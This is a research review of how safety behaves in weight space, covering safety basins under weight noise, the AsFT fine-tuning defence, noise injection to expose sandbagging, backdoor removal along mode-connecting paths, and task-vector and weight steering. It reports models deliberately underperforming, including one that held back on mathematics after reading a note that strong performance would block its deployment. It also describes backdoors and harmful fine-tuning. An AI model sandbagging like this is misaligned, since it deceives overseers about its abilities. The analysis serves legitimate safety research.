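Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, using greedy decoding. All of the copies refused, but they worded their answers differently, so the flatness inside the basin isn't just a result of noise too weak to change any tokens. The test used only one prompt, though, of a kind that safety training covers directly.

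The most direct evidence on whether the edge of the safety basin is specific to safety is how its width compares with that of the basin for basic ability. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the two basins were about equally wide, so random noise strong enough to break the models' refusals also breaks much else. In their Mistral model the safety basin was considerably narrower, so some levels of noise remove some of the model's safety but leave its basic ability intact. Basins also widen with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model.

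Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 at five points along one random line in weight space, giving it a simple sum and a request for a tutorial on creating computer viruses at each point. The sample responses show that failures can occur in an irregular order.

| α | The sum | The virus request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Offers guidelines |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refuses |
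| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

Safety failed before arithmetic on one side of the original model and after it on the other. The response at −0.25 confirms that a fluent, competent and unsafe model can lie on a random line. But these are single responses from one direction, and the refusal-phrase score counts the gibberish at ±0.5 as successful attacks. The check with Llama Guard 2 helps with the second problem, because a classifier trained to recognise harmful content is less likely to flag gibberish.

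### The worst direction and the directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, using gradient steps to increase the loss while holding the length of the perturbation fixed. Along the direction they found, safety, knowledge, mathematics and coding had all collapsed by the smallest step they plotted. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on the basin's thickness in that direction, and it doesn't identify a boundary specific to safety.

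Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. Along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, safety changed much as it does under random noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with a sharper edge. The adversarial direction came from 10 steps of fine-tuning on AdvBench, in which the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Safety collapsed along this direction while the other abilities remained intact. This selective loss differs from the paper's abstract, which describes adversarial fine-tuning as degrading capabilities in general.

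Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along two gradients, one from Betley and colleagues' insecure-code data and one from matching secure code. The AdvBench basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, while MMLU scores held up about equally well in both. Here the basin's boundary separates models of similar competence that behave differently, which rarely happens with random noise.

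The distances involved show why the size of a basin in random directions says little about fine-tuning.

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| From its base model to the chat version | 26 |
| From the chat version to the long-context version | 152 |
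| Random noise with standard deviation 0.003 | 251 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a DeepSeek reasoning model built on it | 359 |
| From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues take 251 as the radius of the basin and argue that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside it, which would explain why earlier abilities survive. But the AdvBench run moved the weights less than any other run. The table gives no safety score for it, though such training made the model start its answers with "Sure, here is". The base model, which has not had the chat version's safety training, is only 26 from the chat model. A ball of radius 251 around the chat model therefore contains models that nobody would call safe, even though nearly all random samples from the ball refuse harmful requests.

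Random noise usually moves the model very little along any given direction, which resolves the apparent contradiction. Noise with a total length of 251 typically moves the model about 0.003 along the direction of the AdvBench run, while the run itself moves it 0.071, about 24 times as far. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive from noise tolerance has to cover such directions too, so its radius is about 0.01.

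They also propose that damage from random noise is an upper bound on damage from benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their measurements on a small GPT-2 model contradict this when we account for how far each method moves the weights. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 raised the loss on the original training text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, raised it to 4.90 while moving the weights only a hundredth as far.

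Evidence is mixed on whether noise tolerance can rank models by how much they forget in fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a GPT-2 model throughout pretraining, it tolerated more noise and forgot less in later fine-tuning than an ordinary model. A model they trained with random noise on its internal activations also tolerated weight noise better than the ordinary model, but it forgot more when fine-tuned on C4. These experiments measured language loss in models with 127 million weights, so they don't show that a developer could widen the safety basin of a large chat model in the same way.

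### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT* starts from the observation that safety tolerates much larger changes in some directions than in others. Its reference direction is the alignment direction, d_aligned, which is the weights of a safety-trained chat model minus those of its base model. The harmful direction, d_harm, comes from fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples. The narrow safety basin is then a set of points on the plane through these two directions:

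{ (α, β) : S(θ + αd̂_aligned + βd̂_harm) ≤ S_threshold, |α| ≤ ε₁, |β| ≤ ε₂ }, with ε₁ ≫ ε₂.

To measure the asymmetry, the researchers recorded the largest perturbation that each model tolerated in each direction.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The basin is thus 13 to 67 times longer than it is wide on these planes. It can't extend indefinitely, because moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction reaches the base model.

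The fine-tuning method built on this finding splits each weight change ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, C⊥ΔW. It then penalises the perpendicular part:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖².

In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA on 1,000 news-classification examples, with harmful examples making up 0% to 20% of the data. Averaged over these mixtures, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%. With 20% harmful data, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0%. The method worked for values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and also reduced harmful answers in Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2.

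The geometric explanation is less convincing than these results. *AsFT* describes the space perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main source of danger. But in a space with seven billion dimensions, the perpendicular space includes all but one dimension. Random directions lie almost entirely within it, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate large random changes, so being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a direction harmful.

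The similarity measurements are also inconclusive. *AsFT* reports an average cosine similarity to the alignment direction of 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, and interprets the lower figure as a sign of safety-related structure. But the random figure is surprisingly high. The formula of Peng and colleagues gives about 0.00001 for seven billion weights and 0.0085 for about 8,800 dimensions, so the calculation may have compared small pieces of the models rather than complete weight vectors.

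AsFT may work simply because it keeps the model close to its starting point. If the penalty leaves only one direction free, it acts almost like a penalty on the total distance moved. As a control, the researchers penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and this didn't reduce harmful answers. But that control restricts only one direction, so it would have little effect under either explanation. A more informative test would leave a random direction free instead of the alignment direction, and penalise movement in all the others. The closest comparison they report is with Lisa, another defence that limits how far fine-tuning can drift. Lisa's better variant gave unsafe answers 14.5% of the time, and AsFT gave fewer, so it improves on at least one way of staying close, although the two methods also differ in other respects.

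### Noise in models that hide their abilities

Weight noise can also improve a model's score if the model has been holding back. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should rarely make an honest model much better, but might disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated this with five random seeds, and computed the improvement ratio

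φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level.

Some of their models were instructed to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The scores of instructed models rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the ratio on questions about hazardous knowledge was 1.18 when it was sandbagging and 1.07 when it was not. For a password-locked model on school mathematics problems, the ratio was 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it.

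The largest ratio, 10.3, may partly reflect guessing. It came from Phi-3-medium on a multiple-choice science test, and since no score can exceed 100%, the score without noise must have been below 10%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have more than doubled its score. Guessing can't explain the gains on the mathematics problems, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

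Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large in a setting with no instruction to underperform. While looking through files, the model found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and the incentive in the note no longer appeared in their written reasoning.

The sandbagging models underperform in a smaller neighbourhood of weight space than the one in which they keep their ability, so noise can move a model out of the sandbagging region without destroying its ability. In Llama and Qwen, by contrast, refusals persist up to about the same noise level as general ability. A behaviour's resistance to random noise evidently depends on the behaviour and on how it arose. For models instructed to sandbag, the region also depends on the instruction, because the same weights perform normally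 without it.

Later work has been more cautious about noise as a detection method. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The researchers tried fuzzing, which adds noise to a model's weights or activations, only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They report that it showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have helped the second team win. Changing the weights through training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

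## Experiments that interpolate between models

An interpolation experiment measures the models on a path between two trained models. The direction of the path reflects a real difference in training, such as a different dataset, whereas weight noise mostly moves a model in directions that no training run would take. Interpolation can also test whether a region is connected or convex, which noise around one model can't do. For example, if even one weighted average of two good models' weights gives a bad model, the good models don't form a convex set.

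Successful paths are weaker evidence because they cover only the models that researchers chose to connect. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a curved path between two small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy on the path never fell below 99.85%, but the paper only conjectures that all such models form one connected region. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as something AI can generate, also notes that paths between trained models don't prove that all models that generalise well form a single set.

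### Fine-tunes that cluster by dataset

Gueta and colleagues were the first to state the regional view directly. They proposed that models fine-tuned to do well on a dataset lie in a bounded region of weight space, and that the other models in that region do well too.

Their clustering experiment tested the first half of this claim. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-base clustered by dataset with 98% accuracy. A coarser test used three families of task: sentiment analysis, topic classification and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The clusters matched these families with 90% accuracy. Models trained on 200 to 3,000 examples still clustered by dataset rather than by the amount of data. The angle between the models' weight differences from the base model gave clear clusters, but ordinary distance between models did not, so each cluster is a set of similar directions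 from the base model.

Some properties of the training data did not produce a cluster. When the researchers added a group of Twitter datasets, which share a source but not a task, the clustering mostly failed to separate that group, with an F1 score (a measure of matching accuracy) of about 30 out of 100. Safety might or might not produce a cluster. A harmful and a harmless fine-tuning dataset can both consist of medical questions and answers, so clustering by task doesn't imply clustering by safety.

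To test the second half of the claim, Gueta and colleagues took random weighted averages of a group of fine-tuned models and compared their losses with those of models outside the group. When the group shared a dataset or task, the outside models were fine-tuned on a different one. When the group covered classification in general, the outside models were copies of the base model with their weights shifted in random directions by as much as fine-tuning typically shifts them. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the first model had the lower loss.

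| Group | Fine-tuned model beats outsider | Mixture beats outsider | Mixture beats fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entailment dataset (MNLI) | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Entailment datasets | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Classification in general | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

Mixtures usually performed better than the models they combined. Performance soon became poor when extrapolation continued the line beyond either model. Gueta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to stop near the edge of a region where performance is roughly constant and beyond which it drops sharply. Random movements away from the centre of the MNLI models supported this, since performance held up to about the distance of the fine-tuned models and then fell. When all the weights were shrunk towards zero, however, performance held well beyond that distance, and Gueta and colleagues had no explanation.

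These results depend on how the researchers measured loss. Before testing a model on a dataset, they removed its final layer and trained a new one on that dataset. The loss therefore reflects whether the rest of the network contains the information the task needs. A safety score has to be based on the unmodified model's outputs, because a model can contain the information that a request is harmful and still comply.

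The regions also depend on the base model. Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa-base on the same datasets, and the resulting weights grouped by base model, whatever the fine-tuning data. They infer that each ability has many regions rather than one. They tested only how well the models classified English text and did not measure harmful behaviour.

### Models that solve a task in different ways

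Two models can perform a task equally well while relying on different features of the input. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues created such pairs. They added a small box to each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that the box's position indicated the correct class. They trained one ResNet-18 network on these images and another on the images without boxes. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not change the second's.

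The straight line between the two networks had a loss barrier, even after the researchers matched the networks' neurons. A quadratic curve connected the same networks at low loss. The networks at the two ends of this curve rely on different features, so the models stop using the box somewhere along it, and this change does not show up in the loss.

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both intact. They argue that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for weight symmetries. But mechanistically dissimilar models do not always have a barrier between them. In the earlier model ax₁ + bx₂, the weights (2, 0) use only the first input and (0, 2) use only the second, yet there is no barrier between them.

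Fine-tuning usually leaves a model linearly connected to the one it started from. Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may therefore fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading feature. Linear connectivity is consistent with that outcome but doesn't establish it.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found similar differences that they had not deliberately created. They studied copies of BERT, an earlier language model, fine-tuned the same way on MNLI but with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. Some of the models relied on shortcuts, such as treating a sentence as following from another if it uses the same words. By that rule, "the nurse called the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer called the nurse".

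The researchers ranked the models on a diagnostic test of such pairs, then drew straight lines in weight space between pairs of models from the five best and five worst. Good models connected well with each other, and so did bad ones, but lines between a good and a bad model often crossed a large barrier in the loss. The researchers measured these barriers only on ordinary MNLI examples, so the shape of the loss on ordinary data predicted behaviour on unusual data. A weight-based safety check would need to make the same kind of prediction.

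To group the models, they defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. This catches bumps that the usual barrier misses. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The usual barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But the convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and falls back in the middle stretch.

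Clusters based on the convexity gap predicted diagnostic accuracy much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. They also predicted behaviour on a second task, detecting duplicate questions, whose diagnostic test scrambled word order. But the boundary between clusters was gradual, and good models near it behaved a little more like the bad ones. The clusters also differed in ordinary MNLI performance, so they may partly reflect competence. Plain distance between models followed much the same pattern as the convexity gap, so measuring barriers may not be necessary to find the clusters.

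Juneja and colleagues found two regions on MNLI, but Gueta and colleagues later found only one. Gueta's group used RoBERTa instead of BERT and reported the average loss over ten pairs, which could hide barriers between a few of them. They also replaced each model's final layer, whereas the BERT models kept final layers that had started from different random weights. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. For LoRA fine-tunes of large language models, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports barriers that grow with longer training but stay below 0.35 even when the models heavily overfit.

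Longer training did not reliably move BERT models out of the worse cluster. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger, better cluster, while models deep inside either cluster moved further into it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that developers could use this pattern to predict, early in training, which strategy a model will eventually use.

A model can stay in one part of a low-loss region even without a loss barrier to hold it there. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes low-loss paths on which the curvature rises away from the two ends. The randomness of training then pushes a model back towards the end it came from, even though the loss barely changes along the path. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in some narrow networks, different optimisers lead to separate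 pieces of the zero-loss set. A connected region may therefore act as several separate regions during training.

### Paths between backdoored and repaired models

Backdoors give a clearer test of safety than shortcuts do, because researchers can choose the trigger and measure how often it works. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger pattern to 10% of the images and changing their labels. The trigger worked on at least 98% of test images in both networks. They then joined the networks by the curve

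φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two backdoored networks. They adjusted θ, which controls the bend, to minimise the average loss along the curve on clean images.

With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 classified 88% of clean test images correctly, and the trigger worked only 1.1% of the time. The trigger also usually failed on most other networks on the curve. Most models on a path between two backdoored models can therefore be free of a working backdoor.

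Much of this result comes from the bend in the curve. At t = 0.1 the curve mixes 81% of w₁, 18% of θ and 1% of w₂, so the second backdoored network contributes almost nothing directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,500 images also removed the backdoor, reducing its success rate to 1.5%, with 84% accuracy on clean images. The curve had a larger advantage on photographs of house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods reached 89% accuracy, but the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning and 4.3% of the time on the curve.

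Random noise was far less effective, reducing the first CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21% while the trigger still appeared to work 97% of the time. This looks like the reverse of the sandbagging experiments, in which noise disrupted the hidden behaviour before the underlying ability. But a network would produce similar numbers if it were so damaged that it assigned most images to the attacker's chosen class.

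Zhao and colleagues also connected an ordinary classifier to one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. Along a path fitted using the standard loss, that loss had no barrier, but the loss on adversarial examples did. A path can therefore have no barrier in the loss used to fit it and still cross one in a safety property.

Other experiments bear on how far repaired models are from the backdoored set. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested five methods for removing backdoors from image classifiers, all of which achieved low attack success. They then retrained the repaired networks for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger, and the backdoor quickly returned. Attack success rose to about 82% and 85% on average for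 networks repaired with two of the best methods. The exception was a control in which the defender knew the real trigger and fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels. In one CIFAR-10 setting, retraining after this repair raised attack success only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

Linear interpolation between each network's weights and those of the backdoored network helps explain the difference. For most repaired networks, attack success had passed 20% by the time the backdoored network's share of the mixture was somewhat more than half. For the control, attack success stayed at 2% or less until that share exceeded about 80%. The networks that relearned the backdoor easily were thus closer to the boundary of the backdoored set, at least along the line to the backdoored network.

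Min and colleagues describe the result as a barrier between two basins, but they plot the error on triggered images, which is near 0% at the backdoored end and near 100% at the repaired end. Kiss and colleagues define a barrier for models with roughly equal loss. Their definition would give a barrier of about 50 percentage points here even if the error rose steadily from one end to the other. The experiment locates the boundary of the backdoored set on each line, but it doesn't establish that a stretch of bad models separates two groups of good ones.

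They used the finding to design a defence that calculates each training update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network, then applies it to the repaired one. This moved the boundary further away, and attack success after retraining was 4.6% in the same CIFAR-10 setting. The defence trains on reconstructed triggers, as did one of the five methods that failed, so the triggers alone can't explain the improvement.

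In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the repair method of Zhao and colleagues against a wider range of attacks. A defender usually has only one backdoored network, and so uses a fine-tuned copy of it as the other end of the curve. Both ends can then lie in the same basin, and every network along the curve may keep the backdoor. The method brought attack success below 15% in only one of 16 CIFAR-10 tests, against a simple patch trigger.

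Their alternative uses weight symmetry to create a more distant end point. They reorder the network's neurons to match the original as badly as possible, fit a curve between the original and the reordered copy using clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4. This network has largely lost the backdoor, but also some accuracy, so they match its neurons to the original's, fit a second curve between the two, and again take the network at t = 0.4. Three rounds of this procedure brought attack success below 15% in all 16 CIFAR-10 tests and all 16 tests on a larger image collection. Accuracy typically fell by two to four points on CIFAR-10 and by more in most tests on the larger collection.

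The mathematical support for this method is weaker than its results. Peng, Yang and colleagues prove that poor neuron matching raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. With a higher bound, the backdoor could fail, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

| Ends of the path | Path | Behaviour between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained backdoored networks | Curve fitted on clean images | Mostly clean |
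| A backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy | Curve fitted on clean images | Often still backdoored |
| A backdoored network and its reordered copy | Curve fitted on clean images | Backdoor weakens, with some loss of accuracy |
| A backdoored network and a repaired one | Straight line | Backdoor returns at a point that depends on the repair |

Across the four cases, some paths between backdoored networks stay backdoored and others do not. One reason is that a fitted curve is itself trained. Clean images place little constraint on how a network responds to the trigger, so the result depends on the end points and the fitting process. Including triggered images with the attacker's labels in the fitting data would probably have produced curves that stayed backdoored throughout. The clean networks on Zhao and colleagues' curve therefore don't prove that the backdoored set is disconnected.

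### Lines between language models that behave differently

Yao and colleagues point out that most evidence of connecting paths comes from classifiers. Language models write open-ended text, so their behaviour can vary by degrees. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They generated text from models whose weights lie on the straight line between those of the two fine-tuned copies, and used a separate classifier to score the text's sentiment.

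The text became steadily more positive as the weights moved towards the positive model, and its quality, measured by its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, stayed stable. After the prompt "The movie was", favourable words became more likely and unfavourable words less likely. The sentiment trend continued some way beyond both ends of the line. This resembles a dial more than a basin, because the behaviour changed gradually instead of staying constant and then shifting abruptly.

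Rofin and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the short distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Near the base model θ₀, a smooth behavioural score f is approximately linear:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

If this approximation held across a whole neighbourhood, the models with a score below c would be those satisfying

∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) < c − f(θ₀).

This set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Checking whether a model belongs to it would take a single dot product, so it would meet the requirement for a simple description. The sentiment results are compatible with a half-space but don't confirm one. The researchers note that a smooth transition requires only that the score keep changing in the right direction, and their widest test covered 400 models on one two-dimensional plane.

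*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) also found gradual changes when interpolating linearly from models with weaker safety training to models with stronger safety training. The success rate of jailbreaks fell slowly along these lines, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. Safety therefore varied among similarly competent models, with no sign of a sharp boundary.

Chen and colleagues ran the closest test with a harmful fine-tune. They moved Qwen2.5-7B along a direction in weight space obtained by fine-tuning on AdvBench, and the model lost its safety but kept its other abilities. A line from a safe chat model to an unsafe one can therefore cross the safety boundary while staying in the region of competent models. However, this fine-tuning taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which is different from emergent misalignment.

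### A missing test of emergent misalignment

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain can produce either a broadly misaligned model or, with an added penalty, one that misbehaves only in that domain. No published experiment appears to test directly whether a low-loss path joins the two kinds of model, though the test would be fairly simple.

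Researchers would fine-tune one chat model on bad medical advice with and without the penalty, using several random seeds for each. They would then mix the weights of a narrow model θ_N and a broad model θ_B as (1−λ)θ_N + λθ_B. If the fine-tuning used LoRA, they should mix the products BA rather than the separate factors. Averaging the factors gives

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂),

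and the two middle terms belong to neither model.

Researchers would measure the loss on the medical data, the rate of bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and general ability at each of perhaps 20 values of λ. The broad model has a lower training loss than the narrow one, so the barrier should be measured as the rise in loss above the λ-weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Lines between two narrow models and between two broad models would serve as controls, following the design of Juneja and colleagues. A barrier that appeared only on lines between a narrow and a broad model would suggest that the two kinds of model occupy different basins.

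A low barrier seems more likely, because all the models would start from the same chat model and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. If broad misalignment rose along the line while the medical loss stayed flat, the boundary between narrow and broad misbehaviour would run through a single low-loss region, and a developer could not tell from the training loss alone when a model had crossed it.

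If the straight line did have a barrier, the next step would be to fit a curve using the medical data alone. Most models on this curve might be broadly misaligned, since such models fit the data better, so the curve could show whether the two kinds are connected but not where the boundary normally lies. Ordinary training might also supply a path, because narrow models became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. If the medical loss stayed low throughout, each of those runs traced a low-loss path from a narrow model to a broad one. Checking this by measuring the loss on weights saved during a run would take less compute than fitting a curve.

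## Experiments that add and subtract weight changes

Besides interpolating between models, researchers can take the weight change from one training run and reverse it, combine it with others, or apply it to a different model. If a trait such as toxicity corresponded to the same direction throughout a neighbourhood of weight space, these operations would add or remove the trait predictably.

### Task arithmetic

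Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the basic method. They fine-tune a pretrained model θ₀ on a task to get a task vector τ, then edit the model by

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ,

where λ is a scale that they tune on held-out data. Adding one vector with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Using −τ continues the line from the fine-tuned model through the pretrained one and out the other side.

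"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes using subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. The researchers fine-tuned the model on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. A classifier scored 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
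| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to increase the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | Over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the improvement depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. The last row shows that a broken model can get a perfect toxicity score.

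Adding task vectors also worked. With image classifiers, adding the vectors for two tasks gave a single model that had, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. Adding the vectors for all eight tasks kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and Ilharco and colleagues suspect this is why they interfere so little.

Some combinations worked as analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, the researchers started with a task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the vector for unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the one for unlabelled Amazon text. A mid-sized T5 language model reached 93.0% accuracy this way, compared with 92.3% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels and 93.4% on Yelp labels.

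### When weight changes add up

The earlier network with output w₂w₁x shows why small weight changes combine almost linearly. At weights (1, 1), its output is x. Adding either (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1) to the weights raises the output to 1.1x. Adding both raises it to 1.1 × 1.1 × x = 1.21x, very close to the 1.20x we would get by adding their separate effects. With changes ten times as large, the output is 2 × 2 × x = 4x, whereas adding the separate effects would give 3x.

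For a general network f and two task vectors with scales a and b, the lowest-order interaction between them is

ab · τ₁ᵀHτ₂,

where H is the Hessian of f. Halving both scales cuts this term to a quarter but only halves the linear effects. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a bound of the same kind for a model's internal activations. The error of the linear approximation is at most proportional to the square of the overall scale, multiplied by a measure of curvature. How small a change has to be therefore depends on the model. Their method for combining fine-tunes adds a learned correction for each combination, multiplied by the product of the scales, so the correction disappears when only one fine-tune is in use.

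Linearity is only part of the explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, replaced CLIP models, which match images to text, with their linear approximations and repeated the addition of eight task vectors. For the smallest model, addition raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 57.1% in the linear version and to 71.4% in the original network, which evidently benefits from non-linear effects. Subtraction, however, removed tasks more completely in the linear version.

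They argue that what task arithmetic needs is weight disentanglement. Let Dᵢ be the set of inputs for task i, with no overlap between tasks. The condition is

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ, and f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets.

A model is disentangled if each vector changes its outputs only on that vector's own inputs. A linear model can violate this condition, because one vector may shift the outputs on every input. A disentangled model can also respond non-linearly to each vector.

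To measure interference, the researchers counted how often a prediction changed when they added a second task's vector. This was rare near the pretrained weights but became more common at scales above 1. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines disentanglement as holding at every choice of scales, a stricter condition than these CLIP models meet. Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as an untrained network.

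The definition doesn't suit many safety properties, because a model can be sycophantic or malicious in response to almost any input. Changing one trait can therefore change others. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, subtracted a hallucination direction from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and tested the edited model with system prompts that encouraged bad traits. On a 100-point scale, its hallucination score fell from 98 to 2, its "evil" score from 95 to 26, and its sycophancy score from 92 to 51. The other two reductions were helpful here, but a developer can't assume that a weight change will affect only the intended trait.

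### Steering with two opposite fine-tunes

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any shift in topic, length or style. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to isolate a trait by fine-tuning one copy of a model towards it and another towards its opposite. They generate the training data by having the model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait or its opposite, then remove the system prompt before fine-tuning. If the resulting weights are θ⁺ and θ⁻, the direction for the trait is

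w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

Contrastive weight steering takes the difference, w, between the weight changes from two fine-tunes. Adding a multiple of w to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the fine-tunes move the weights by (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then w = (0, 2), because the movement they share along the first axis cancels.

The main comparison is with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Fierro and Roger tested both methods on inputs quite unlike the simple questions used in training.

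- **Sycophancy:** Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these inputs. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it with users who were always wrong. Weight steering reduced the sycophancy that this training had caused.
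- **"Evil":** When models answered multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions directly, steering through activations carried over less well than steering through weights. When models reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer.
- **Refusal:** Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fierro and Roger built a refusal direction from a narrow set of extremely harmful questions and tested it on harmful questions phrased like mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, whereas activation steering with the same data did not. Simply mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly far.

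They acknowledge that the tasks were simple, that they compared against only one kind of activation steering, and that they checked for side effects only with multiple-choice tests.

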